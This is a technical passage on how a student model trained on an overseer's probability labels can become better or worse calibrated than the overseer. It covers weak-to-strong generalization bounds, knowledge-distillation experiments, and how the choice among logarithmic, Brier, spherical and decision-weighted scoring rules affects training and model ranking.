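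Extremizing does harm when the original forecasts are already too extreme. *Forecast combinations* recounts Hora's 2004 result that averaging can improve calibration when the individual forecasters are overconfident. Suppose both reviewers double the log-odds that their 80% signals justify, and so report 0.94 or 0.06. Their average is 0.94 when both signals are positive, 0.5 when they conflict and 0.06 when both are negative. These are the true probabilities, so extremizing the average would make a calibrated soft label overconfident.

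The right amount also depends on how much the parties' evidence overlaps, which the developer can't determine from the labels. In the example with signals A and B, the student's 0.61 was too low because B held evidence that the reviewer lacked. Suppose instead that B is only a clue to what the reviewer saw, matching A 68% of the time and having no other connection to the patch. The developer would collect the same combinations of B and q, and the student would again learn 0.61, but now 0.61 would be correct and a factor of 3.2 would turn it into an overconfident 0.8. To distinguish the two situations, the developer needs true outcomes or outside knowledge of who sees what.

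## Can the student become better calibrated than the overseer?

A student can become better calibrated than its overseer without seeing a true outcome, but only if the overseer's errors average out among patches that look the same to the student, or the student cannot reproduce those errors.

### Errors that average out

Suppose every patch of a certain kind has a 70% chance of being correct, and the reviewer reports 0.5 or 0.9 at random, equally often. 70% of the patches are correct whichever number the reviewer reports, so the reviewer has an ECE of 0.20 and a Brier score of 0.25. The student learns the average report, 0.7. Its ECE is zero and its Brier score is 0.21, the lowest possible without more information about the patches.

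The student is fully calibrated here only because the average report is right. If the reviewer said 0.6 or 1.0, the student would learn 0.8 and have an ECE of 0.10, which is still half of the reviewer's 0.20. The student also needs enough judgments to estimate the average well, since the mean of 25 reports of 0.5 or 0.9 is typically off by 0.04. A student that memorizes its training labels may not average them.

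Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the student after each small batch of labels, so random errors in the labels disturb it at every step. Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026), in *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*, analyze a student that trains on true probabilities plus noise that averages to zero. If the student can represent the true probabilities, learning them is still optimal despite the noise. When the labels are noise-free probabilities, the student's expected distance from the best model keeps shrinking toward zero. When they are true outcomes, some error remains that depends on the step size. Noisy probabilities also leave some error, but less than outcomes do unless the noise is too large. The theory assumes a well-behaved loss surface, which a real neural network may not have.

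### Errors that the student cannot represent

A constant bias can also shrink if the student cannot represent it. Suppose half of the patches have tidy comments and half don't, and both kinds are correct 70% of the time. The reviewer always says 0.9 for tidy patches and 0.6 for untidy ones. A student whose features don't include comments has to give both kinds the same probability, and 0.75 fits the labels best. Its ECE is 0.05, compared with 0.15 for the reviewer.

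Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a general result of this kind. Weak-to-strong generalization means that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels outperforms the weaker model. For squared loss, they showed that

E[(p − η)²] ≤ E[(q − η)²] − E[(p − q)²],

where E is the average over all patches. The student's error is at most the overseer's error minus the misfit, which is the distance between the trained student and the overseer's labels. In the example, the overseer's error is 0.025 and the misfit is 0.0225, which leaves 0.0025 for the student.

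We can draw the example on a graph, with the probability for tidy patches on the horizontal axis and the probability for untidy patches on the vertical axis. The overseer is at (0.9, 0.6) and the truth is at (0.7, 0.7). The student can reach only points on the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal. Training projects the overseer's point onto the diagonal, which puts the student at (0.75, 0.75). The overseer, the student and the truth form a triangle with a right angle at the student, so the result follows from Pythagoras' theorem. If the student's options form a convex region instead of a line, the angle at the student is at least 90 degrees, and the equation becomes an inequality.

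The proof follows the same picture. Writing η − q as (η − p) + (p − q) and squaring gives

E[(q − η)²] = E[(p − η)²] + E[(p − q)²] + 2E[(η − p)(p − q)].

The inequality holds if the last term is not negative. If it were negative, moving the student slightly toward the truth would also bring it closer to the overseer's labels. But the trained student is already the closest available function to those labels, so the term cannot be negative.

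This argument requires the small step to lead to another function that the student can learn. That is guaranteed if the learnable functions form a convex set that includes the truth. The set is not convex if, for example, the student can state only 0.7 or 0.95. If the true probability is 0.7 and the overseer's label is 0.9, this student would choose 0.95, which is further from the truth than the label. Convexity holds if the developer trains only the last linear layer of a network to predict numbers under squared loss, but it generally fails when training changes the whole network.

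The requirement that the truth be available to the student matters even more. Suppose that tidy patches really are correct 90% of the time and untidy ones 60%. The same reviewer's probabilities are now exactly right, and the student's 0.75 for both is a mistake. The labels, the student and the misfit of 0.0225 are unchanged, but the misfit now measures how much accuracy the student lost relative to the reviewer. Charikar and colleagues saw this in simulations when they swapped the roles of the two models, and also when they kept the roles but cut the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250. With less data, the larger network learned a worse internal representation than the smaller one. In this theory, a strong student is one with a good representation, whatever its size.

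A developer can measure misfit without true outcomes, but needs outside evidence to know whether the misfit is a gain or a loss. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version of the guarantee for a student that can only come close to the truth. If the best available student is a mean squared distance ε from the truth, the guarantee weakens by a term of order √ε. A typical error of 0.05 makes ε = 0.0025 and √ε = 0.05, which is twice the reviewer's total error in the example, before any constant factor. Another term shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of labels, so making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many labels.

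In the synthetic experiments, the gain matched the misfit almost exactly. Small transformers then labeled data for a larger one that predicts properties of molecules. For one property, lipophilicity, the misfit was a useful guide to the gain but exceeded it for all eight overseers. The students' squared errors ranged from 1.07 to 1.24, and each was 0.04 to 0.17 higher than its overseer's error minus the misfit.

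### Other losses

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to every Bregman divergence, and so to the extra losses of other strictly proper rules. For the logarithmic rule it becomes

E[KL(η‖p)] ≤ E[KL(η‖q)] − E[KL(p‖q)].

The student has to train with reverse KL, and the guarantee for reverse KL in the previous section is a case of this result.

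The convexity condition is harder to satisfy with probabilities. A classifier usually ends in a logistic layer, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, and the average of two logistic curves is not a logistic curve. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore let the student use a weighted average of k logistic layers, which adds an error term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

For a single logistic layer and training with forward KL, a related equation holds:

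E[KL(p‖η)] = E[KL(q‖η)] − E[KL(q‖p)].

This result requires the true probability η to be a logistic function of the same features, and training to reach the exact minimum. At that minimum, the product of q − p and any feature averages to zero, which removes the cross term. However, the quantity that falls is KL(p‖η), and the student's extra logarithmic loss, KL(η‖p), can rise at the same time.

In Mulgund and Pabbaraju's experiments, the smallest GPT-2 language model labeled four text datasets for three larger GPT-2 models, each with 100 logistic layers. The students always had a lower test loss than the overseer, and larger students had a higher misfit and a lower loss. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, contrary to the inequality. A likely reason is that the students could not learn the true function, since even those trained on true labels had a substantial test loss.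 When the researchers measured error against the best student trained on true labels instead of against the truth, the gain and misfit were closer.

Xu and colleagues don't require convexity or assume that the student can represent the truth. Their inequality adds a remainder to the right-hand side. For squared loss, the remainder is twice the product of the student's root-mean-square error and its root-mean-square distance from the average overseer. This average is taken over all the overseers that could have produced this student. If the student matches the average, the remainder is zero and the gain equals the misfit. If the student's error and its distance from the average are both 0.1, the remainder is 0.02, and the misfit has to exceed 0.02 to guarantee any gain. The developer can't calculate the remainder without knowing the student's error. The result also holds only on average over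 random overseers and students, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular student will beat its overseer.

In one worked example, the overseer is a linear model with random weights and the student is a very wide network with a fixed random first layer. The student removes half of the overseer's random variation when there are half as many labels as overseer weights, but almost none when the two numbers are nearly equal, because it then has enough labels to copy the overseer. The example is extreme because its assumptions make the average overseer's predictions shrink to zero in the limit, so the labels are almost entirely noise. In experiments on product reviews, students trained on the combined predictions of several overseers had a lower test loss than students trained on a single overseer's, mostly because their predictions varied less.

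### Lower loss with worse calibration

The misfit results concern the student's distance from the true probabilities, which is not the same as its calibration. Suppose half of the patches have an 80% chance of being correct and half have a 20% chance. An overseer who always says 0.5 is calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. A student that distinguishes the two kinds but says 0.95 and 0.05 has a Brier score of

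0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.95² = 0.1825.

The student is a much better forecaster, but it is overconfident and has an ECE of 0.15. In Murphy's decomposition, it gains 0.09 from resolution and loses 0.0225 from miscalibration.

Training on a calibrated overseer can also lower the loss while worsening calibration, this time by making the student underconfident. In the earlier example with signals A and B, suppose the overseer's signal is right 70% of the time and the student's is right 95% of the time. The overseer honestly reports 0.7 or 0.3 and has a Brier score of 0.21. The student learns to predict 0.57 when the true probability is 0.95, and 0.43 when it is 0.05. Its Brier score is 0.19, better than the overseer's, but its ECE is 0.38, compared with 0 for the overseer.

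Calibration can also improve while the loss gets worse. The reviewer who judged 100 patches in the first section had an ECE of 0.12 and a Brier score of 0.228. A student that couldn't tell those patches apart would learn to report the reviewer's average, 0.68, for every patch, although 60% of them are correct. Its ECE would be 0.08, but its Brier score would be 0.246.

This distinction matters for a recommendation by Xu and colleagues. Their inequality for cross-entropy includes the entropy of the student's predictions, and they conclude that lower entropy, meaning more confident predictions, helps the student outperform its overseer. But changing the student's confidence also changes the other terms in the inequality. If the true probability is 0.7, moving the student from 0.7 to 0.9 nearly halves its entropy but raises its expected logarithmic loss by 0.154, as in the first section. More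 confidence therefore harms a calibrated student, although it helps an underconfident one up to a point.

### A bound on the student's calibration error

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, address calibration directly. They use the marginal calibration error (MCE), which adds up the calibration gaps for all possible answers. It ranges from 0 to 2, and for yes-no questions it is twice the ECE. Let D be the average KL(q‖p), the disagreement that training minimizes. Their theorem states that

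|MCE(student) − MCE(overseer)| ≤ 2√(1 − exp(−D)).

They draw two lessons from this. The developer should avoid a poorly calibrated overseer, and a student that imitates its overseer closely will end up with similar calibration. The table shows how much the bound allows the student's calibration error to change, in either direction. Disagreement is in nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms:

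| Disagreement D | Allowed change in MCE | Allowed change in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.31 |

A disagreement of 0.01 nats is small, about the difference between a probability of 0.5 from the overseer and 0.57 from the student. Yet if the overseer's ECE is 0.05, the bound allows the student's ECE to be anywhere from 0 to 0.15. Pinsker's inequality, a standard alternative to the one in the proof, would reduce the allowed change in MCE only from 0.20 to 0.14.

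The theorem is also false as stated. Suppose half of the patches are correct, and x determines which ones. An overseer who always gives 0.5 is calibrated. If a student assigns 0.57 to every correct patch and 0.43 to every wrong one, its disagreement with the overseer is about 0.01 nats, and the bound allows an MCE of at most 0.20. But because every patch rated 0.57 is correct and every patch rated 0.43 is wrong, the student's ECE is 0.43 and its MCE is 0.86.

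The proof mistakenly treats the frequency of correct patches among those with the same prediction as the true probability given x. The argument does bound a different quantity, the average distance between stated and true probabilities. In the counterexample, that distance falls from 0.50 to 0.43, well within the limit. So close imitation keeps the student about as far from the true probabilities as its overseer, but it doesn't guarantee similar calibration. A student that can already distinguish working patches from broken ones could end up like the one in the counterexample if its predictions still differed slightly between the two after training on constant labels of 0.5.

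### Experiments with language models

Yao and colleagues tested weak-to-strong training on four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 1 billion parameters. The task was to pick the less harmful of two responses to a prompt. They split the data into three sets of 4,000 examples. They fine-tuned the overseers on the true labels of the first set, had them label the second set to train the students, and tested both overseers and students on the third.

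Students were more accurate with larger overseers, but larger students tended to have a higher ECE. For a given student, ECE fell and then rose as overseer size increased. The researchers suggest that this U-shape reflects a trade-off between the overseer's calibration and the student's disagreement with it. Their theorem doesn't hold for calibration error, so the pattern still needs an explanation.

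The results of longer training are the most direct evidence on whether students can become better calibrated than their overseers. The smallest model in each family was the overseer. Pythia-70M had an accuracy of 92.45% and an ECE of 0.049, and the smallest GPT-2 had 90.95% and 0.042. The larger students started out more accurate than their overseer but worse calibrated. As they trained for longer and imitated the overseer more closely, both their accuracy and their ECE fell toward the overseer's. GPT-2 XL eventually became less accurate than its overseer.

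In this case, weak supervision produced better answers with less reliable probabilities. This is weak evidence about weak-to-strong training in general, because it comes from one dataset and small models. The overseers had also learned from true labels and were right more than 90% of the time, so the result may not apply to a reviewer who consistently misses a certain kind of fault.

### Calibrated and uncalibrated teachers

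Much more evidence comes from knowledge distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher model's probabilities. The teacher is usually larger and more accurate, and the goal is a student that performs almost as well but takes less compute to run.

Hebbalaguppe, Baranwal and colleagues, in *Calibration Transfer via Knowledge Distillation*, compared teachers trained with and without calibration methods. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the teacher was a network with 2.24 million parameters. One student, WRN-40-1, had a quarter as many, and the other, MobileNetV2, was about the same size as the teacher. The table gives each model's ECE in percent; the abbreviations are methods for improving calibration during training:

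| Teacher's training | Teacher | WRN-40-1 student | MobileNetV2 student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.04 | 15.18 | 6.05 |
| CPC | 10.70 | 9.02 | 3.64 |
| MMCE | 5.62 | 2.02 | 1.83 |
| MixUp | 4.76 | 1.21 | 2.94 |
| AdaFocal | 2.24 | 1.19 | 2.44 |
| MDCA | 1.57 | 0.98 | 1.52 |

Better-calibrated teachers generally produced better-calibrated students, and ten of the twelve students had a lower ECE than their teacher. The teacher's calibration didn't fully determine the student's, since the ordinary teacher's two students had ECEs of 15.18% and 6.05%. Differences of a few tenths of a point could easily be sampling noise.

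The students' loss also included the true labels, which gave them a source of correction that a student trained only on an overseer's judgments lacks. The paper's theoretical argument that calibrated teachers produce calibrated students covers only linear models. It also uses a much weaker condition than calibration, namely that the average prediction equals the base rate. The overconfident student that predicted 0.95 and 0.05 would meet that condition.

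The researchers also tried a small teacher with a large student, which is closer to the situation of a weaker overseer. A MobileNetV2 with 2.25 million parameters taught a ResNet-50 with 23.5 million on CIFAR-10. The ECE values are again in percent:

| Training method | Small model, trained directly | Large model, trained directly | Large model, taught by the small one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.30 | 6.65 | 4.24 |
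| Temperature scaling | 0.96 | 1.91 | 1.07 |
| MMCE | 1.20 | 2.74 | 1.02 |
| MDCA | 0.99 | 1.18 | 0.66 |
| AdaFocal | 0.79 | 1.08 | 0.68 |

With every method, the large model was better calibrated when the small one taught it than when it trained directly. The student was clearly worse calibrated than its teacher with ordinary training, but slightly better calibrated with three of the four calibration methods. However, the larger student wasn't more capable than its teacher. With ordinary training, the ResNet-50 was 88.6% accurate and the MobileNetV2 was 89.9% accurate. The experiment shows that calibration can pass from a smaller network to a larger one, but it doesn't test what happens when the student is more capable than its teacher.

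When a MobileNetV2 taught another MobileNetV2, the ECE fell from 3.30% to 0.99% after ordinary training and from 0.99% to 0.48% with MDCA. A student can therefore become better calibrated than a teacher of the same size, at least when the loss includes true labels.

In *Revisit the Essence of Distilling Knowledge through Calibration*, Fan, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained students only on the teacher's outputs, without the true labels. The researchers changed the teacher's calibration by raising or lowering its temperature, which leaves its top answer the same. The students' accuracy fell as the teacher's ECE rose. However, temperature also changes how much information the teacher's probabilities give about the less likely classes, so calibration may not have been the cause. The study measured the students' accuracy but not their calibration.

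In a separate simulation where the true probabilities were known, the same researchers trained one set of models on those probabilities and another on the outcomes. With 100 classes, the models trained on true probabilities averaged 94.87% accuracy over five runs, compared with 94.00% for those trained on outcomes. Their accuracy also varied much less between runs, from 94.7% to 95.2% rather than from 91.5% to 95.5%. Morad and colleagues similarly found that students were up to 4.27% more accurate with Bayesian teachers, which average over many plausible versions of a network and are usually better calibrated.

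Some of this should carry over to weaker overseers. A student that fits its labels closely learns the average report whichever model is larger, so correcting an overseer's overconfidence before training should make the student less overconfident too. Improvements that come from a student's limitations are less likely to carry over. A small student may smooth out a teacher's errors because it lacks the capacity to copy them, while a more capable student can copy more of them. The calibration methods in these experiments also relied on true labels, which a developer may not have for tasks that only the student can do well.

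## When does it matter which proper scoring rule is used?

If a student has unlimited labels, enough capacity to fit them and enough time to finish training, every strictly proper rule leads it to the same answer, the overseer's average report m(x). Machete (2011), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, recalls Leonard Savage's remark that any reason to prefer one of these rules must come from the ways in which real forecasters depart from the ideal. Students depart from it because they can't represent every function of x, they see a limited number of labels, and developers often stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. Each of these limits leaves some error, and the choice of rule affects how that error is spread across the student's predictions.

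### Decision thresholds

Suppose the developer merges a patch (adds it to the program) whenever the student's probability that it is correct exceeds a threshold c. Let the loss be c for merging a wrong patch and 1 − c for rejecting a correct one, scaled so that the two add up to 1. Merging then has the lower expected loss exactly when the true probability is above c. A threshold of 0.9 suits a team for which merging a wrong patch is nine times as bad as rejecting a correct one.

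Apart from some technical conditions and added constants, every proper rule for yes-no events is a sum of such costs over all thresholds, with a weight w(c) for each:

S(p, 1) = ∫ₚ¹ (1 − c)w(c) dc, S(p, 0) = ∫₀ᵖ c·w(c) dc.

If the patch is correct, stating p leads to a wrong rejection at every threshold above p, and the first integral adds up the losses from those rejections. The second integral does the same for wrong merges. Mark Schervish proved the most general version of this result in 1989, and *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) uses it to compare training losses.

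A constant weight of 2 turns the integrals into (1 − p)² and p², which is the Brier rule. A weight of 1/(c(1 − c)) gives −log p and −log(1 − p), the logarithmic rule. In general, w is the second derivative of the curve H from the first section with its sign reversed, which also gives the weight for the spherical rule:

| Rule | w(c) | At c = 0.5 | At c = 0.9 | At c = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1/(c(1 − c)) | 4.0 | 11.1 | 101 |
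| Brier | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Spherical | 1/(c² + (1 − c)²)^(3/2) | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Accuracy puts all its weight on the threshold c = 1/2. The spherical rule slightly favors thresholds near 1/2, while the logarithmic rule strongly favors those near 0 and 1. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) points out that the logarithmic rule spreads its weight evenly over the log-odds of c. It therefore gives slightly more total weight to thresholds between 0.99 and 0.999 than to those between 0.5 and 0.9. The Brier rule gives the first range about one forty-fourth as much weight as the second.

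A wrong probability only changes decisions whose thresholds c lie between the stated probability p and the true probability η. Each changed decision adds an expected loss of |η − c| before weighting, so the extra loss d(p, η) is the integral of |η − c|w(c) over that interval. For the Brier rule, this is (p − η)², as before.

### Rare events

Suppose a certain kind of patch has a 1% chance of opening a security hole. One student puts the chance at 0.01% and another at 5%.

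| Stated probability | Extra Brier loss | Extra logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.036 |
| 0.05 | 0.0016 | 0.025 |

The first student has the smaller absolute error, so it gets the better expected Brier score. But it understates the risk a hundredfold, while the second student overstates it only fivefold, so the second gets the better expected logarithmic score.

Which student's forecast is more useful depends on the cost of a precaution. Suppose a security hole costs 1,000 units. If an audit costs 1 unit, every patch with a risk above 0.1% is worth auditing. The first student's forecast leads the developer to skip an audit worth 10 units on average, for a net loss of 9. If an audit costs 20 units, only patches with a risk above 2% are worth auditing, and the second student's forecast leads the developer to run an audit worth only 10 units on average, for a net loss of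 10. The logarithmic rule therefore suits developers when precautions are cheap and failures are expensive.

Madani (2024), in *Tracking Changing Probabilities via Dynamic Learners*, prefers the logarithmic rule for a similar reason. Mistaking a one-in-a-hundred event for a one-in-twenty event can do more harm than mistaking 0.55 for 0.5, although the second difference is larger. But the logarithmic rule still penalizes the same relative error much more for common events than for rare ones. A student that overstates a probability of 0.5 as 0.55 incurs about 100 times as much extra logarithmic loss as one that overstates 0.01 as 0.011, and 2,500 times as much extra Brier loss. Common events can therefore dominate the average under either rule, so a developer who cares mainly about rare failures should also score those cases separately.

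### Limited capacity and limited data

The choice of rule doesn't matter under some limits on a student's capacity. For example, a student that must give the same probability to several kinds of patch will state the average report for those patches under any strictly proper rule. The rules lead to different results when the student's probabilities for different patches constrain each other in more complicated ways.

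For example, suppose the student's only feature is the number of tests a patch has passed, and its log-odds must be a multiple b of that number. Half of the patches have passed one test and half have passed three. The overseer's average reports are 0.70 and 0.99, which no single value of b can match. The best fits are:

| | One test passed | Three tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's average report | 0.70 | 0.99 |
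| Student, logarithmic rule | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Student, Brier rule | 0.73 | 0.95 |

The overseer estimates that 1% of the patches with three passed tests are wrong. The student trained with the logarithmic rule estimates 3%, and the one trained with the Brier rule estimates 5% but is closer to the overseer's estimates on the other patches. More generally, *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2019) shows that every strictly convex Bregman loss leads to the same parameters if the model can represent the true average, but the parameters may vary with the loss if it can't.

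Even when the student can represent the truth, one rule may need more labels than another to find it. *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) notes that moving away from the logarithmic rule usually loses some statistical efficiency but gains robustness or easier computation. Suppose the true value of b in the example is 1, so the true probabilities are 0.73 and 0.95, and the student trains on outcomes. By the standard large-sample formula, the Brier rule then needs about 56% more labels than the logarithmic rule to estimate b equally well. A yes-no outcome with probability η has variance η(1 − η), which is small when η is near 0 or 1. The logarithmic rule gives more weight to these more predictable outcomes, while the Brier rule weights all outcomes equally.

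That argument assumes that each label is a random yes or no, but the noise in a soft label depends on the overseer. If the overseer's reports vary by the same amount around 0.73 as around 0.95, it is correct to treat them as equally precise, and the advantage shifts to the Brier rule. In the same example, the logarithmic rule then needs about 57% more labels than the Brier rule. The usual training loss may therefore not make the best use of soft labels. Asking the overseer to judge some patches twice would show how the noise varies.

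### Training that stops early

*Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2010) analyzes a classifier's training loss as a combination of a scoring rule and a link, which turns the classifier's output into a probability. The rule and the link both affect how much a label changes the student. With the usual logistic layer, the student's output is the log-odds.

For an overseer's report q, the derivative of the loss with respect to p is (p − q)w(p), and the derivative of p with respect to the log-odds is p(1 − p). The gradient with respect to the student's log-odds is the product,

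(p − q)·w(p)·p(1 − p).

For the logarithmic rule the last two factors cancel and leave p − q. For the Brier rule the gradient is 2(p − q)p(1 − p). If the overseer says 0.2, the gradients are:

| Student's probability | Logarithmic | Brier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.150 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.192 |
| 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.031 |
| 0.999 | 0.80 | 0.002 |

Under the logarithmic rule, the further the student's probability is from the overseer's, the more the student changes, but under the Brier rule the gradient shrinks again once the student becomes very confident. If the student's probability is 0.98 and the overseer's is 0.2, the gradient is about 25 times as large under the logarithmic rule. If training consisted of very small steps on this one label, with the same learning rate for both rules, the student would take about six times as long to fall from 0.98 to 0.5 under the Brier rule. Doubling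 the Brier rule's learning rate would make the two rules' updates equal when the student's probability is 0.5, but the fall would still take about three times as long.

The Brier rule can protect a capable student from a weaker overseer's mistakes. Suppose the student learned in earlier training that an unusual-looking technique works, but the reviewer rejects patches that use it. Under the Brier rule, the student learns from the reviewer mostly on cases where the student is unsure, so if the developer stops training early, the student still rates the technique highly.

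The same property preserves the student's own mistakes. Suppose the student has learned that 99% of patches are safe and predicts 0.99 for nearly all of them. The reviewer finds a real security hole in one and gives it 0.1. The gradient is 0.89 under the logarithmic rule and 0.018 under the Brier rule. Under the Brier rule, then, the label has little effect on the student, even though it is one of the few that could teach it about rare dangers. A student that is confidently wrong at the start of training has the same problem on a larger scale.

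The Brier rule slows learning from labels that contradict a confident student, whether or not the student is right. It also doesn't give an unusual label less weight than other labels for the same x, because the factor p(1 − p) is the same for all of them. If nine reviewers say 0.98 and one says 0.2, both rules eventually lead to the average, 0.902. The protection is therefore temporary, and only an improper loss could keep ignoring such a label after training converges. Before relying on early stopping, a developer could test a sample of the patches on which a confident student and the overseer disagree. If the student is usually right about them, slow learning from those labels is an advantage.

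### When two rules rank models differently

Developers also use scoring rules to choose between students, or between saved versions of one student. Patton proves that all proper rules agree on which of two forecasters is better if one has all of the other's information, both use correctly specified models, and neither model's parameters contain estimation error. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking may depend on the rule.

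The first condition fails easily, even when reviewers are honest and well calibrated. Suppose half the patches are correct. One reviewer finds conclusive evidence about 8% of the patches, reports 0 or 1 for those, and reports 0.5 for the rest. A second reviewer has a weak clue about every patch and reports 0.65 for half of them and 0.35 for the other half.

| Reviewer | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
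|---|---|---|
| Conclusive evidence on 8% of patches | 0.2300 | 0.638 |
| Weak clue on every patch | 0.2275 | 0.647 |

The reviewer with the conclusive evidence scores better than the other under the logarithmic rule but worse under the Brier rule. These are exact expected scores, so more data wouldn't resolve the disagreement. A student and its overseer often have evidence that differs in this way, so a claim that the student has outperformed the overseer should name the scoring rule.

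Patton found the same sensitivity in forecasts of US inflation. Under squared error, the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts beat a survey of professional forecasters, which in turn beat a survey of consumers. The order changed under Bregman losses that penalize errors in one direction more heavily. Patton recommends telling forecasters in advance which loss will determine their score, because asking for "the mean" or "the probability" leaves open which errors matter most to avoid.

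Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, compared ten people who had all forecast the same 21 world events. The correlation between their ranks under the Brier and logarithmic rules was only 0.15. One person, who tended to give extreme probabilities, ranked third under one rule and last under the other. With so few people and events, a few confident mistakes can change the ranking, so 0.15 is probably not typical. Earlier work had found that the popular rules largely agree. Merkle and Steyvers report that Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, found high correlations overall but large changes in rank for some individuals, especially when questions had more than two possible answers.

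To check whether a ranking of models depends on the threshold weights, the developer can plot each model's average decision loss at every threshold, which is called a Murphy diagram. If one model's curve is never above the other's, no proper rule can rank the other model higher. If the curves cross, each model is better for decisions at the thresholds where its curve is lower. A small gap between the curves may be due to chance, and *Comparing Predictive Accuracy in the Presence of a Loss Function Shape Parameter* (Barendse and Patton, 2020) develops statistical tests for comparisons across such a range of losses.

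### Arguments for the logarithmic, Brier and spherical rules

One information-theoretic argument for the logarithmic rule is that its extra loss is the KL divergence, which measures how many additional nats a code based on the student's probabilities would need to record the outcomes. The logarithmic score also determines how fast a gambler's wealth grows if they stake it in proportion to the stated probabilities. Such a gambler is ruined by giving zero probability to something that happens. This is a good model for a developer only if the developer's losses compound in the same way. Losses from a faulty patch may not, because a team that merges one can usually revert it.

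Supporters of the logarithmic rule also value its locality, meaning that the score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) argues for this property. Suppose two students answer a question with three possible answers, and both give the correct one a probability of 0.5. One puts the other 0.5 on a single wrong answer, and the other splits it evenly between the two wrong answers. The logarithmic rule scores them equally. The Brier rule, summed over the answers, gives the first a penalty of 0.5 and the second a penalty of 0.375. Someone who cares only about what happened may find that difference arbitrary, but someone who wants to know how close the student came to choosing a wrong answer may find it useful. For yes-no questions, every rule is local because p also determines 1 − p.

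The main argument for the Brier rule is that it is bounded. Its worst possible loss on a yes-no question is 1, whereas the logarithmic loss is 13.8 when a student gives a probability of one in a million to something that happens. Across 1,000 patches, that single forecast raises the average loss by 0.014, more than the gap between the two reviewers in the table above. A few wrong outcomes in the test data can therefore decide which model wins under the logarithmic rule. One remedy is to set a minimum probability. Madani uses 0.01, which caps the loss at about 4.6, but the resulting rule is only approximately proper.

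Whether a scoring rule is bounded matters less in training than in evaluation. With a logistic output, the gradient of the logarithmic rule is p − q, which never exceeds 1 in size, however large the loss. Unbounded scores cause more trouble when they are used as rewards in reinforcement learning.

The Brier rule's extra loss is symmetric, meaning that reporting q when the true probability is p adds as much expected loss as reporting p when the true probability is q. Patton credits Savage with showing that squared error is the only Bregman loss with this property. Symmetry is convenient when a developer wants to measure the distance between two forecasters without deciding which is right. It is less attractive for rare dangers, where reporting 0.01% when the risk is 1% may be much worse than the reverse.

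The spherical rule is also bounded, and it depends only on the ratios between the stated probabilities, so it can score a model that assigns many possible answers weights that don't add up to 1. This is no advantage for a student that answers yes-no questions. The spherical rule also gives a confident student an even smaller gradient than the Brier rule does (0.016 for p = 0.98 and q = 0.2). There is little reason to prefer it in this setting, except perhaps to check whether a result depends on the choice between the other two rules.

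### Rules fitted to a decision

A developer who knows the relevant threshold can choose weights that concentrate around it. Buja and colleagues propose a family of rules with

w(c) = c^(α−1)·(1 − c)^(β−1).

Setting α = β = 0 gives the logarithmic rule, and α = β = 1 gives the Brier rule up to a factor of 2. To focus the rule on a threshold c, the developer keeps α/(α + β) equal to c and raises both parameters. A team with a merge threshold of 0.9 could use α = 9 and β = 1, or α = 18 and β = 2 for a sharper focus. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) similarly uses asymmetric weights for medical risk models, to reflect the consequences of a clinical decision.

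A fitted scoring rule helps when the student has to give up accuracy at some probabilities to be accurate at others. Buja and colleagues expect the largest gains for inflexible models, such as linear ones, and smaller gains for flexible models. A capable student is usually flexible, so it may gain little from training on the fitted rule unless labels or training time are scarce. The rule can still be worth using to choose between students.

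If a strictly proper rule focuses too sharply on one threshold, it barely distinguishes between forecasts far from that threshold. Merkle and Steyvers consider a rule with α = 30 and β = 90, which concentrates on a threshold of 0.25. Under this rule, always forecasting 0.5 earns practically the same score as always forecasting 0.85. A student trained with it would have little incentive to distinguish those probabilities, and would need retraining if the team later moved its threshold to 0.7.

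Another kind of decision-aware rule adds a fixed penalty whenever the most probable answer is wrong. Without the penalty, on questions with three or more possible answers, the Brier rule can give a lower loss to a student that chose the wrong answer than to one that chose the right answer. For example, a student that gives three answers probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 has a loss of 0.653 if the first is correct, while one that gives them 0.51, 0.49 and 0 has a loss of 0.520 if the second is correct. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) works out the smallest penalty that prevents such reversals. The penalized rule remains strictly proper as long as a fixed rule decides which answer counts as chosen in a tie. If every tied answer counted as chosen, a student could avoid the penalty by giving all answers the same probability.

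Yes-no questions need no penalty, because a forecast on the right side of 1/2 already scores better than any forecast on the wrong side. Adding one would only give extra weight to the threshold of 1/2. The penalty also has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so it can help select among saved versions of a model but can't be used to train one. Ahmadian tested it for selecting image classifiers. With ten classes, larger penalties tended to select models with a better F1 score, a measure of classification performance, but the differences were indistinguishable from noise. With 47 classes, the tendency disappeared. The theory is sound, but these results give developers no practical reason to adopt the penalty.

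### Rules for human overseers

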